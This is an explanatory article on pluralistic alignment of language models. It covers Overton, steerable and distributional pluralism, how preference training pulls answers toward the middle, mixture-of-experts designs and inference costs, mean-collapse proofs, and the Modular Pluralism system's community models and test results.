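# Value experts in language models: modular and mixture-of-experts approaches to pluralistic alignment, and what they cost to run

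## What do pluralistic alignment, expert models and inference cost mean?

Pluralistic alignment is a field of research that aims to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, serve people whose values differ. Developers usually train a chatbot on judgments from many people and fit a single standard to all of them. This works well where people broadly agree on what makes a good answer, but less well on religion, politics or medical ethics. One approach is to divide the work among value experts, which are components that developers have specialised to one community, culture, value or preference. A value expert can be a whole language model, a small add-on to one, or a model that only scores answers. The system selects or combines these experts when a question arrives, and each one it uses adds to the cost of the answer.

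### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose a patient will die without a blood transfusion but refuses one, and someone asks a chatbot whether the doctors should respect her refusal. Part of this question has a correct answer, since anyone can look up what a given country's law says, but people who have thought hard about what the law ought to say disagree. Suppose also that 60% of a population think an informed adult's decision is final, 30% would respect it only after an independent check that she understands the consequences, and 10% think doctors must save her life regardless. "A good answer" can then mean at least three things, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out formally.

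Under Overton pluralism, the model gives one answer that presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The chatbot would explain all three positions on the transfusion and the reasons behind each. Somebody has to choose how much support a view needs to be included, for example whether 10% is enough. A badly drawn window can also produce false balance, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has as one remedy.

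Steerable pluralism means that a model answers from a value or group perspective that the user names. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, and its response must be consistent with a or follow from it. If the user asks for the view of someone who places the preservation of life above every other value, the chatbot should argue for treatment throughout and not return to patient autonomy. The developer has to decide which attributes are permissible. Broad attributes carry a further risk, because an answer "from a Christian perspective" may hide disagreement among Christians about this case.

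Distributional pluralism requires the probabilities of a model's answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. If asked the question many times, the model would call the patient's decision final in about 60% of its answers, ask for the independent check in 30% and insist on treatment in 10%. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but much less useful to the patient's daughter, who asks once and gets, in effect, a random draw. The method also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their frequency, unless the developer filters them out.

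The three aims can conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can always satisfy all of them. Choosing an aim also doesn't settle whose opinions count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population, but it badly misrepresents both groups. This matters particularly for value experts because each is supposed to represent a group.

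To check distributional pluralism, researchers need a number for how far apart two sets of shares are. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon distance. One first averages the two distributions P and Q to obtain a midpoint M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, adds up P(y) × log(P(y)/M(y)) over all answers y. The distance is the square root of this divergence. It is zero when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose a model gives the three transfusion answers with probabilities 90%, 10% and 0%, against the population's 60%, 30% and 10%. The midpoint is 75%, 20% and 5%, the divergence comes to about 0.11 and the distance to about 0.33. A direct KL comparison of the population with the model would be infinite, because the model never gives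 an answer that some people hold; the midpoint avoids this. With natural logarithms the same distance would be 0.28, so it is sensible that Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both the base and whether they report the divergence or its root. For a sense of scale, Sorensen and colleagues give a distance of 0.26 for Japan, measured against the United States, on an international opinion survey.

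### Preference training and its pull towards the middle

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a very large body of writing. They then adjust it to behave as an assistant, and preference training is part of that adjustment. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these marks the developers train a reward model, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, is typically a language model converted to output a single score. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

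P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the scores r that make the recorded choices most likely. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and puts the ratio of the two answers' probabilities directly into the training loss (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

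The score r(y) does not depend on who made the choice. If annotators disagree about the transfusion, the reward model must still give each answer one number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context" and prove that preference learning then ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so real training only approximates it.

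In an invented example, 55 of 100 annotators rank "her decision is final" first, "respect it after a check" second and "treat her regardless" last. The other 45 rank the check first, treatment second and the patient's final say last. The final say beats each alternative for 55 annotators, so its Borda count is 0.55. The check beats treatment for all 100 and the final say for 45, so it wins with a count of 0.725, even though most annotators prefer the final say. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a preference for breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mentions the classic complaint that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

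Sorensen and colleagues write that RLHF assumes a fit to the "average" preference, but that word can mislead, because the Borda count records how often people prefer an answer and ignores how much they care. Under this rule, a compromise can win, but so can a majority's mild preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while the poorer students lose information that they need to afford college.

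The later training step can enlarge small differences. In the idealised case, the final probability of an answer y is proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. A score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 1.6 when β is 1, and by about 148 when β is 10. This objective does not require the model to give an answer in proportion to the number of people who hold it. DPO does not solve this problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count.

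However, the Borda result applies to each prompt separately. A prompt that names a perspective has its own comparisons, and annotators who disagree about the transfusion may well agree on what a strict defender of patient autonomy would say. Preference training can therefore leave some room for steerable pluralism even where it narrows the default answer. Mean collapse is a stronger claim, that one model trained on conflicting values settles on an average that fits no group.

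### Two meanings of "mixture of experts"

Writers on value experts often borrow the phrase "mixture of experts", which covers two quite different arrangements.

In query routing, the experts are whole models, and a router selects which of them handles an input. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems in which the router is separate from a pool of independently trained models. The router may be a simple rule or a small trained classifier, and it usually selects a model based on the question's text, before any model generates a response. Most of these systems route by difficulty, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. A pluralistic system can use the same method to route by community or value. It can also use several models for one question, as in Modular Pluralism, where a large model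 draws on a pool of smaller ones.

A sparse mixture-of-experts is a single network. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary, "dense" model every token goes through the same feed-forward network, a block of calculations, within each layer. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, explain how the sparse version replaces this block with N parallel blocks, the "experts". A small router scores them for each token and picks the best K. The chosen blocks process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router:

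output(x) = Σ pₑ fₑ(x), summed over the K chosen experts e.

Here fₑ(x) is what expert e computes from the token's internal representation x, and pₑ is the expert's weight. The router chooses experts separately for each token in each such layer, so a single sentence about the transfusion may pass through many different experts. Developers train the router and experts together with the rest of the network, and usually add a training term that spreads the tokens across the experts. Nothing in this process makes an expert represent a particular community, so a sparse layer will contain value experts in the sense above only if developers design it to.

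The sparse design separates two counts of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Total parameters are all those stored in memory. Active parameters are the ones used to process one token. Writing P_always for the parts that every token uses and P_expert for one expert, summed over the layers, the counts are

P_total = P_always + N × P_expert and P_active = P_always + K × P_expert.

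Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model from Mistral AI, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it at 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. The six unused experts account for the 34 billion difference, so each expert has roughly 5.7 billion parameters and the part that is always active has a little under 2 billion.

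Developers can specialise a dense or sparse model with fewer resources by training an adapter. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's existing weights and trains only a small update to some of them. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. Many adapters can therefore share one copy of the base model. Moslem and Kelleher describe routers that retrieve the most relevant adapters from a pool and blend them for a given question. Developers can also add BA into W permanently, which removes the extra multiplication but ties that copy of the model to one adapter.

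### What an answer costs to run

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and it has two stages. The model first reads the prompt, processing all its tokens in parallel because they are already available. It then writes the answer one token at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each, because each new token depends on the ones before it. It caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

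First-token delay is the time from sending the prompt to receiving the first token of the answer. It grows with the length of the prompt and with any work that must finish before the model starts writing. Throughput is the number of tokens produced per second. It can be measured for one user's answer or for a whole server handling many users at once, and the server figure can be far higher. Memory is used mainly for the stored weights and the cache.

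As a rule of thumb, one forward pass takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 13 billion active parameters therefore needs about 26 billion operations per token. A prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 300 would take about 21 trillion operations, compared with 75 trillion for a dense model with 47 billion parameters. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to all earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It is also only a rough way to compare designs. According to *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), dense and sparse models with the same nominal number of active parameters do not necessarily perform the same number of operations. The paper's parameter count includes, for example, the full table that converts tokens into numbers, although a model looks up only one row for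 each token it reads.

Memory use depends instead on the total number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Mixtral's weights take up 94 gigabytes, although each token uses only 26 gigabytes of them. Memory also limits speed, because the processor must fetch the active weights again for each new token. A processor that fetches 3,000 gigabytes per second needs almost 9 milliseconds for this, which limits a single user's answer to about 115 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. Servers get more out of each fetch by processing many users' tokens at once. This helps sparse models less when batches are small, because different tokens use different experts and a batch may need nearly all the weights.

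Delay, computation and memory need not rise together. Suppose four community models, each fine-tuned on the texts of one community, generate 150 tokens apiece before the main model answers. On four separate machines they can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest, but the operator pays for the memory and computation of all four. If they run one after another on one machine, the delays add up. In both cases, the main model must process 600 more tokens before it produces its first word, though it can process them in parallel.

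## Why might one shared set of weights fail to represent conflicting values?

Proponents of separate value experts usually justify them by pointing to mean collapse, which they attribute to opposed values pulling a shared set of weights in opposite directions. Two papers offer proofs along these lines, but the proofs depend on strong assumptions, and neither shows that a single language model must fail to represent conflicting values.

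### The mean-collapse theorem

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, make the argument most explicitly. CuMA is their own system, which adds several adapters to one model and selects among them by the question and the user's demographic profile. They start from the claim that human values form separate clusters, not a continuous spectrum, and call this property cultural sparsity. To define it, they describe each group k by a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ (its spread) in the model's representation space, the m numbers with which the model represents a text internally. Two groups i and j are culturally sparse if

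(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) ≫ m,

where Σ̄ is the average of the two covariance matrices. The left side is the squared distance between the groups' centres, measured relative to the spread within the groups. The condition is demanding. With 4,096 dimensions the squared distance must far exceed 4,096, which requires a gap of well over one standard deviation in a typical dimension.

Suppose a developer fits a single Gaussian (a bell curve) to everyone's values by minimising the forward KL divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the population distribution and Q is the fitted curve. By the mean-collapse theorem, the best fit is centred on the population mean. This is because the centre affects the loss only through its average squared distance to the data, which is smallest at the mean. For two groups with population shares π₁ and π₂ and means μ₁ and μ₂, the centre is π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂.

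In a one-dimensional example, half the population is centred at −2 and half at +2, with a variance of 1 within each group. The squared distance between the centres is 16, against m = 1. The fitted curve has mean 0 and variance 5, of which 1 comes from the spread within the groups and 4 from the distance of each group's centre from the overall mean. It peaks at 0, where the population's density is only 27% of its density at either group's centre. About 6% of people lie within half a unit of 0, but the curve assigns 18% of its probability there. Within half a unit of +2, it assigns only 12%, although 19% of people lie there. The mismatch grows quickly as the groups move apart. If they were centred at −5 and +5, the population's density at the midpoint would be less than a hundred-thousandth of its density at either centre.

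Sun and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient interference. During training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the error on that example. In a simple case, a model has one adjustable number, c, and gives it as its answer to everyone. At c = 0, examples from the group at +2 pull c up as much as examples from the other group pull it down, so the gradients cancel and training stops at an answer that suits neither group.

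### One reward for several groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a related impossibility result for the reward model. When groups of annotators have different preferences, a shared reward model learns the weighted average of their choices. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers A only 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 74%, so under the Bradley-Terry model A scores about 1.05 higher than B. Separate reward models would give gaps of 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority, so the shared model understates the majority's preference and reverses the minority's.

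The general result compares the parameters φ* of the shared reward model with the parameters φᵤ* that fit group u:

‖φ* − φᵤ*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D.

Here η(u) is the group's share of the annotations, and D limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score. The group's distinctiveness, ε, is how much further u is from some comparison group than any other group is. In the example, the guaranteed mismatch is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues then show that a language model trained on the shared reward must do worse by group u's standards than one trained for u alone. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. Their published formula for this shortfall appears to drop a square in the last step, which changes the size of the guarantee but not the conclusion that it is positive.

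The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is linear in fixed features, pooled preferences that still fit the Bradley-Terry form, and one group that is furthest from the rest. The effect also appears in an experiment without these assumptions, although it used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. One group wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 72% for the majority.

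However, this result concerns a shared reward, and the paper's remedy still uses a single language model. Chakraborty and colleagues train one reward model per group, then at each step improve the language model for the group it currently serves worst. By the two groups' standards, the resulting model beat the original in 57.5% and 60% of comparisons, while a model trained on the ten-to-one pooled reward won 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, but it suggests that a better training signal can help opposed groups without separate language models.

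### What the proofs leave open

Unlike a single Gaussian, a language model assigns a separate probability to every possible next token, so it can put half its probability on "yes", half on "no" and none in between. Ordinary training on text also minimises a forward KL divergence, but a model this flexible reaches the minimum by matching the population's own distribution. Given enough survey answers to the transfusion question, the model would learn to give the three views in 60%, 30% and 10% of its answers. The same loss therefore produces collapse in a single Gaussian and distributional pluralism in a language model. Sun and colleagues present the Gaussian as a simplified stand-in for a dense model, but the theorem's conclusion depends on that simplification.

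A language model can also change its answer when the prompt identifies the user. Suppose the input for the groups at −2 and +2 includes a label s, which is −1 for the first group and +1 for the second. A model that answers w × s has only one weight, and w = 2 fits both centres. Examples from both groups now move w towards 2, so the interference disappears. Real values don't mirror each other so neatly, but the example shows that one set of weights can give different groups different answers. In Sun and colleagues' proof that CuMA avoids collapse, CuMA receives the user's profile, while the single Gaussian is the same for every user. The proof therefore shows the benefit of knowing the profile, but not that the model also needs separate adapters. The MaxMin-RLHF result likewise need not apply to a reward model that receives the annotator's group as input.

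Gradients may still interfere badly in practice, because a real network has limited capacity and learns many things at once. Researchers could test this directly by comparing the gradients that examples from different groups produce. Sun and colleagues infer interference mainly from the lower test scores of dense models. Interference could explain those scores, but so could CuMA's separate encoder for the user's profile and its larger number of trainable parameters than the single-adapter models in the comparison.

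Their other evidence is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Entropy was about 1.38 for the dense models and about 1.17 for CuMA, and Sun and colleagues read the higher figure as hedging between cultures. But high entropy may be correct where a group is divided. If the 60%, 30% and 10% were the shares of people holding each view within one community, a model that always predicted the majority view would have zero entropy and would misrepresent 40% of the members. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. CuMA's predictions also lie closer to the actual survey answers, which is more informative than its lower entropy because this comparison takes the real spread of opinion into account.

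Halpern and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no predefined groups. They learn a small set of reward functions so that, for any two answers, the share of functions that score the first higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of population size. This supports using several reward functions, but not assuming that each should represent a culture.

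### Do aligned models narrow the range of views?

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that one shared set of weights does fail to represent conflicting values, although the pattern differs from mean collapse. The theorem predicts answers that are too spread out and centred on the middle. According to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark for pluralism, earlier studies found that RLHF concentrates probability on a few survey answers, which is closer to the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

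*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison with human preferences and introduces the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday chatbot prompts and chose between responses written to reflect different values along two dimensions, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o rated their answers. In English, almost every model's answers were secular-rational and favoured self-expression, but only 41% of the human scores fell in that region. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi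 some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

People's scores formed a single peak near "balanced", and the models' scores fell to one side of it, so these models had not settled on the human average. The single peak also counts against cultural sparsity, under which we would expect separate clusters. It doesn't rule sparsity out, because each person's score is an average over several prompts and the options always included a balanced response. A population could be moderate on average and still split into two groups on particular questions.

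The same work gives good reason to think one set of weights contains views that its default answers leave out. When the researchers drew four independent answers from a model, the set included at least one traditional answer in 15% of cases and at least one survival-oriented answer in 30%, averaged across models. When they instead asked the model for four responses representing diverse values, without naming the values in question, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

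A separate value expert can't learn a value that is missing from its training comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models towards one value at a time, so no conflicting values competed for the weights. The tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance when the candidate answers in the training data were drawn independently, but won around 70% to 90% of comparisons when the candidates were deliberately varied.

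Narrowing also affects which subjects a model mentions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared models from eight open families before and after post-training, the stage that includes preference training. The researchers asked the models for the best solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and measured how varied the solutions were. Post-training narrowed the range, and a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader one. This is some support for specialised models, although the study measured the range of topics, not values. Peter and colleagues also acknowledge that some narrowing is welcome, since post-training should remove inaccurate and toxic text.

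These findings don't settle whether an aligned model can still adopt another view on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each end of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. They then tested the models on new questions, some from areas of life absent from the training.

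Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all questions. They were highly steerable at first, but with more training they increasingly failed to follow explicit instructions to take the opposite side. Preference training with RLHF and DPO had the same effects. The models' ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer, but it also declined. This weakens the objection that a single model can simply adapt to whoever is asking, because the training that sets its default can damage its ability to adapt. However, the experiment used one-sided training, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it describes deployed models, whose training combines many aims.

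In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which action matched the requested view. It recognised the view but refused to follow it in only a small share of cases. Dierking and colleagues restored much of the lost steerability by fine-tuning the models only on questions about which action matched which view. This left the default mostly unchanged and required no separate experts.

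## How does a large model draw on a pool of community models?

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the main model's weights unchanged and puts the differing values into a pool of smaller language models. Each of these community models comments on the user's question, and the main model reads the comments before it answers. The system was designed with proprietary chatbots in mind, which outsiders can prompt but can't retrain. A developer who finds that a community is poorly represented can add one small model to the pool, which costs much less than retraining a large one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that present several distinct voices, still uses the system as an example of how to produce pluralistic answers.

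### From comments to an answer

The default pool has six community models, each consisting of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its own adapter. Feng and colleagues trained the adapters on six collections of mostly American text: three of news and three of Reddit posts, with one of each type from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources. They trained each adapter to predict the next token, so a community model learns from how its community writes, without labels for the answers the community prefers. They made only one pass through the texts, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, whereas developers often train adapters at rates nearer 10⁻⁴. The six models may therefore have stayed fairly close to the original Mistral.

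When a question arrives, each community model writes a comment of up to 512 tokens. The next step depends on the kind of pluralism the developer wants.

For Overton pluralism, the main model acts as a summariser. It receives the question, all six comments and an instruction to comment on the situation with their help. In one published example, the question was whether taking down 4chan, an anonymous internet forum known for extreme content, is justified. One community model wrote that the owners of a private platform may remove what they like. Another wrote that a shutdown would violate free speech, and a third that it could backfire by driving users to more hidden sites. The main model answered in a single paragraph that described the removal as a possible step against harmful content, then raised free speech, the discretion of private platforms and the risk of backfiring.

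For steerable pluralism, the main model reads the six comments, picks the one that best reflects the value or group the user named, and answers from it. In the transfusion example, if all six comments defend the patient's refusal, none will suit a user who wants the case for treatment. The main model chooses a comment based on content, regardless of which model wrote it, so a request for a conservative view could lead to a comment from a left-leaning community model.

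*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the complexity and delay of running several models for one answer and instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

### Averaging one answer per community

Distributional pluralism needs a different procedure. The main model answers the question once for each comment, seeing only that comment, and the system records the probability of every answer option. Writing dᵢ for the distribution that follows comment i, the final distribution is

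d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and give each community's share of the population.

Suppose three communities make up 40%, 35% and 25% of a population, and a survey asks whether people agree with some statement. After reading the comment from the largest community, the main model gives "agree" a probability of 0.8. With the comment from the community of 35% the probability is 0.3, and with the comment from the smallest it is 0.5. The system then predicts

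0.40 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.105 + 0.125 = 0.55,

so 55% of the population should agree. If the shares were 20%, 55% and 25%, the same three answers would give 0.45 and the majority would be on the other side. A developer can make this change without retraining anything, but someone has to decide which population the weights describe. This procedure also needs the main model's answer probabilities, which a provider may not disclose, while summarising and selecting need only its text.

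Averaging also makes the result less certain. If the main model were completely sure each time, with probabilities of 1, 0 and 1, the original weights would still give 0.65. This helps with models that preference training has made overconfident. *Modular Pluralism* reports that the entropy of ChatGPT's answers on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, rose from 0.40 to 0.71 for the preference-trained version and stayed at about 1.06 for the version without preference training. The paper takes the second result as a sign that the method doesn't succeed merely by spreading probability more widely. This is reasonable for the version without preference training, but it doesn't show how much of the preference-trained version's improvement comes from the communities and how much from averaging.

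The experiments used equal weights by default, so a question about opinion in Japan drew on the same six American-trained community models, in the same proportions, as a question about opinion in the United States. Only an added line in the main model's prompt identified the country. The published results therefore provide little evidence of how well population weights work.

### The original tests

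Feng and colleagues ran their tests in 2024 with six main models: ChatGPT, LLaMA2 in three sizes, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. All are now old and much weaker than current systems. Each had an "aligned" version, with assistant and preference training, and an "unaligned" version without it. For ChatGPT, the aligned version was GPT-3.5-Turbo and the unaligned version was davinci-002, although the researchers weren't certain that GPT-3.5-Turbo had been trained from davinci-002.

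Feng and colleagues compared the full method with three baselines. The plain baseline is the main model alone. The prompted baseline adds a sentence asking for diverse values and perspectives. In the one-expert baseline, the main model reads a short description of each community model, routes the question to one of them, and uses its comment when writing the answer. This is a form of query routing, though the paper calls it a mixture of experts. Unlike in the full method's steerable procedure, the main model chooses before seeing any comments.

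Two of the tests use Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of situations and the values that bear on them. The coverage test uses 3,132 situations and measures what share of the listed values appear in an answer. A separate classifier checks whether any sentence of the answer reflects a given value. In the steering test, the model is given a value and a situation and judges whether the value supports or opposes the action. A three-way version adds the option "either". Scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the possible answers so that a common answer doesn't dominate. In the OpinionQA test, the model predicts the most common answer in a named American group, such as Republicans or college graduates. GlobalOpinionQA uses surveys from many countries, and the score is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the real answers.

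The results for aligned ChatGPT were:

| Test | Plain | Prompted | One expert | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values covered (%) | 19.3 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 29.0 |
| Steering, two-way (balanced accuracy, %) | 80.9 | 82.1 | 70.0 | 85.7 |
| Steering, three-way (balanced accuracy, %) | 53.9 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 68.7 |
| OpinionQA (accuracy, %) | 53.1 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (distance, lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

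The full method had the best score on every row, but the one-expert baseline did worse than plain ChatGPT on four of the five, so using a value expert can make an answer worse. On the two-way test, plain ChatGPT was right about 81% of the time, and a comment from one much smaller model lowered that to 70%. Aligned LLaMA2-13B started at 51.5%, close to guessing, and rose to 59.5% with a single comment and 74.4% with the full method. A likely explanation is that a comment from a 7-billion-parameter model helps a weak main model but can mislead a stronger one. Reading all the comments before choosing seems to reduce the damage, but the comparison doesn't establish this firmly because the full method changes both the number of comments and when the main model chooses.

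ChatGPT gained much more from the full method in the three-way test than in the two-way test. The three-way test adds an "either" option, for values that can count both for and against an action. Several comments that disagree may make these cases easier to identify.

The coverage figures depend heavily on the classifier. With a second classifier, *Modular Pluralism* reports 55% coverage for the full method and 25% for plain ChatGPT, and the one-expert baseline moves from last place to second. The full method leads under both classifiers, but the percentages mean little. The score also doesn't correct for answer length, even though a longer answer has more chances to match a value, because a single matching sentence is enough.

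A main model must also be able to use the comments. Among the aligned LLaMA2 models, coverage rose from 19.3% to 36.3% for the one with 70 billion parameters and from 17.1% to 29.4% for the one with 13 billion, but fell from 16.8% to 15.0% for the one with 7 billion. The smallest model probably couldn't combine six passages into a coherent summary. Newer models should summarise better, but the comments may also give them less new information.

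Human judges also preferred the full method. Feng and colleagues showed five annotators 100 pairs of answers and asked which better reflected pluralistic values. Against the prompted baseline, the strongest competitor, the full method won 62.9% of comparisons and lost 17.1%. With GPT-4 judging 600 pairs, it won 46.0% and lost 29.5%. A figure caption lists the two margins (45.8 and 16.5 points) in the opposite order from the paper's text, but the chart labels match the text, where the larger margin is the human result. The human result comes from a small sample, since the 100 pairs covered all three baselines. Its percentages fit 22 wins, 7 ties and 6 losses.

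Another test used MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas with two possible actions each. The ideal model puts all its probability on the accepted action in clear cases and 50% on each action in ambiguous ones. Aligned Gemma-7B's distance from this ideal was only 0.008 in clear cases but 0.459 in ambiguous ones. With natural logarithms, complete certainty about one action in an ambiguous case gives a distance of 0.465, so Gemma was almost always certain. The full method lowered the ambiguous figure to 0.354 and barely changed the clear one. For LLaMA3-8B, the distance fell from 0.393 to 0.329 in ambiguous cases but rose slightly in clear ones, from 0.012 to 0.024. However, the researchers chose the 50% target themselves rather than taking it from a survey. People may divide unevenly on an ambiguous case, and this test would penalise a model that predicted the real division.

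The pool's American sources affected the results on real survey data. The improvement on GlobalOpinionQA was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. For unaligned LLaMA2-13B, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 for the plain model to 0.296. On OpinionQA, the gains were greatest when the named group was a political party, the division that the default community models represent most directly. A considerable gap remains even under the full method. ChatGPT's distance of 0.316 is larger than the 0.26 that Sorensen and colleagues report between Japanese and American opinion, although the two figures may use different logarithms.

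These results are good evidence that reading several comments helped the models of 2024, but weaker evidence that the comments helped because they came from different communities. None of the baselines gives the main model six comments from the ordinary Mistral model without its adapters, so the benefit could come partly from extra text or repeated sampling. The prompted baseline is also weak, since its general request for diverse perspectives isn't well suited to a question about one group's most common answer. Other researchers have since compared the system with newer methods, as *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) does using the official code, and some of the results are less favourable.

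### How much of the comments reaches the user

A community model's comment can influence the user only if the main model passes it on. To measure how often this happens, Feng and colleagues used a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. They counted a comment as reflected if at least one sentence of the final answer followed from it, and a sentence as new if it followed from none of the comments. On average, an answer reflected 51.2% of the comments, and 33.8% of its sentences were new.

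The researchers describe the main models as generally faithful to the comments, but on this measure nearly half of the comments were not reflected, or about three in a pool of six. Comments from the Reddit models were reflected more often than those from the news models, at 57.7% against 44.7%. There was no significant preference for left, centre or right. The figure for new sentences may be too high, because a sentence that combines points from two comments might not follow from either alone. The figure for reflected comments can overstate faithfulness when comments resemble each other, because one bland sentence can count for several of them.

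Similarity among the community models' comments is a concern in the published examples. In the example about euthanizing an injured animal, none of the six comments rejected euthanasia outright, and most recommended compassion, veterinary advice and a careful decision. The objection that all living creatures have a right to live, and that humans shouldn't decide when an animal's life ends, came from the main model. In the 4chan example, some comments set out arguments on both sides, as a general-purpose chatbot would. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with the adapters' light training.

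Feng and colleagues regard new sentences as a benefit, because the main model can fill in perspectives that the pool lacks. This is plausible for a user who wants a broad overview. The additions are less welcome if the aim is to let a community speak for itself, since the main model drops half the comments and adds a third of the sentences, and its preference training was the reason for using community models. Stronger main models reflected more comments but also added more of their own material, so using a better model won't necessarily remove this influence.

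### Adding a community

Because the community models are separate, a developer can change the pool without modifying the main model. Feng and colleagues used CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions from online communities, to train additional community models for whole continents. They then reran GlobalOpinionQA with one of these added to the six political models. Adding the Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding the African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same.

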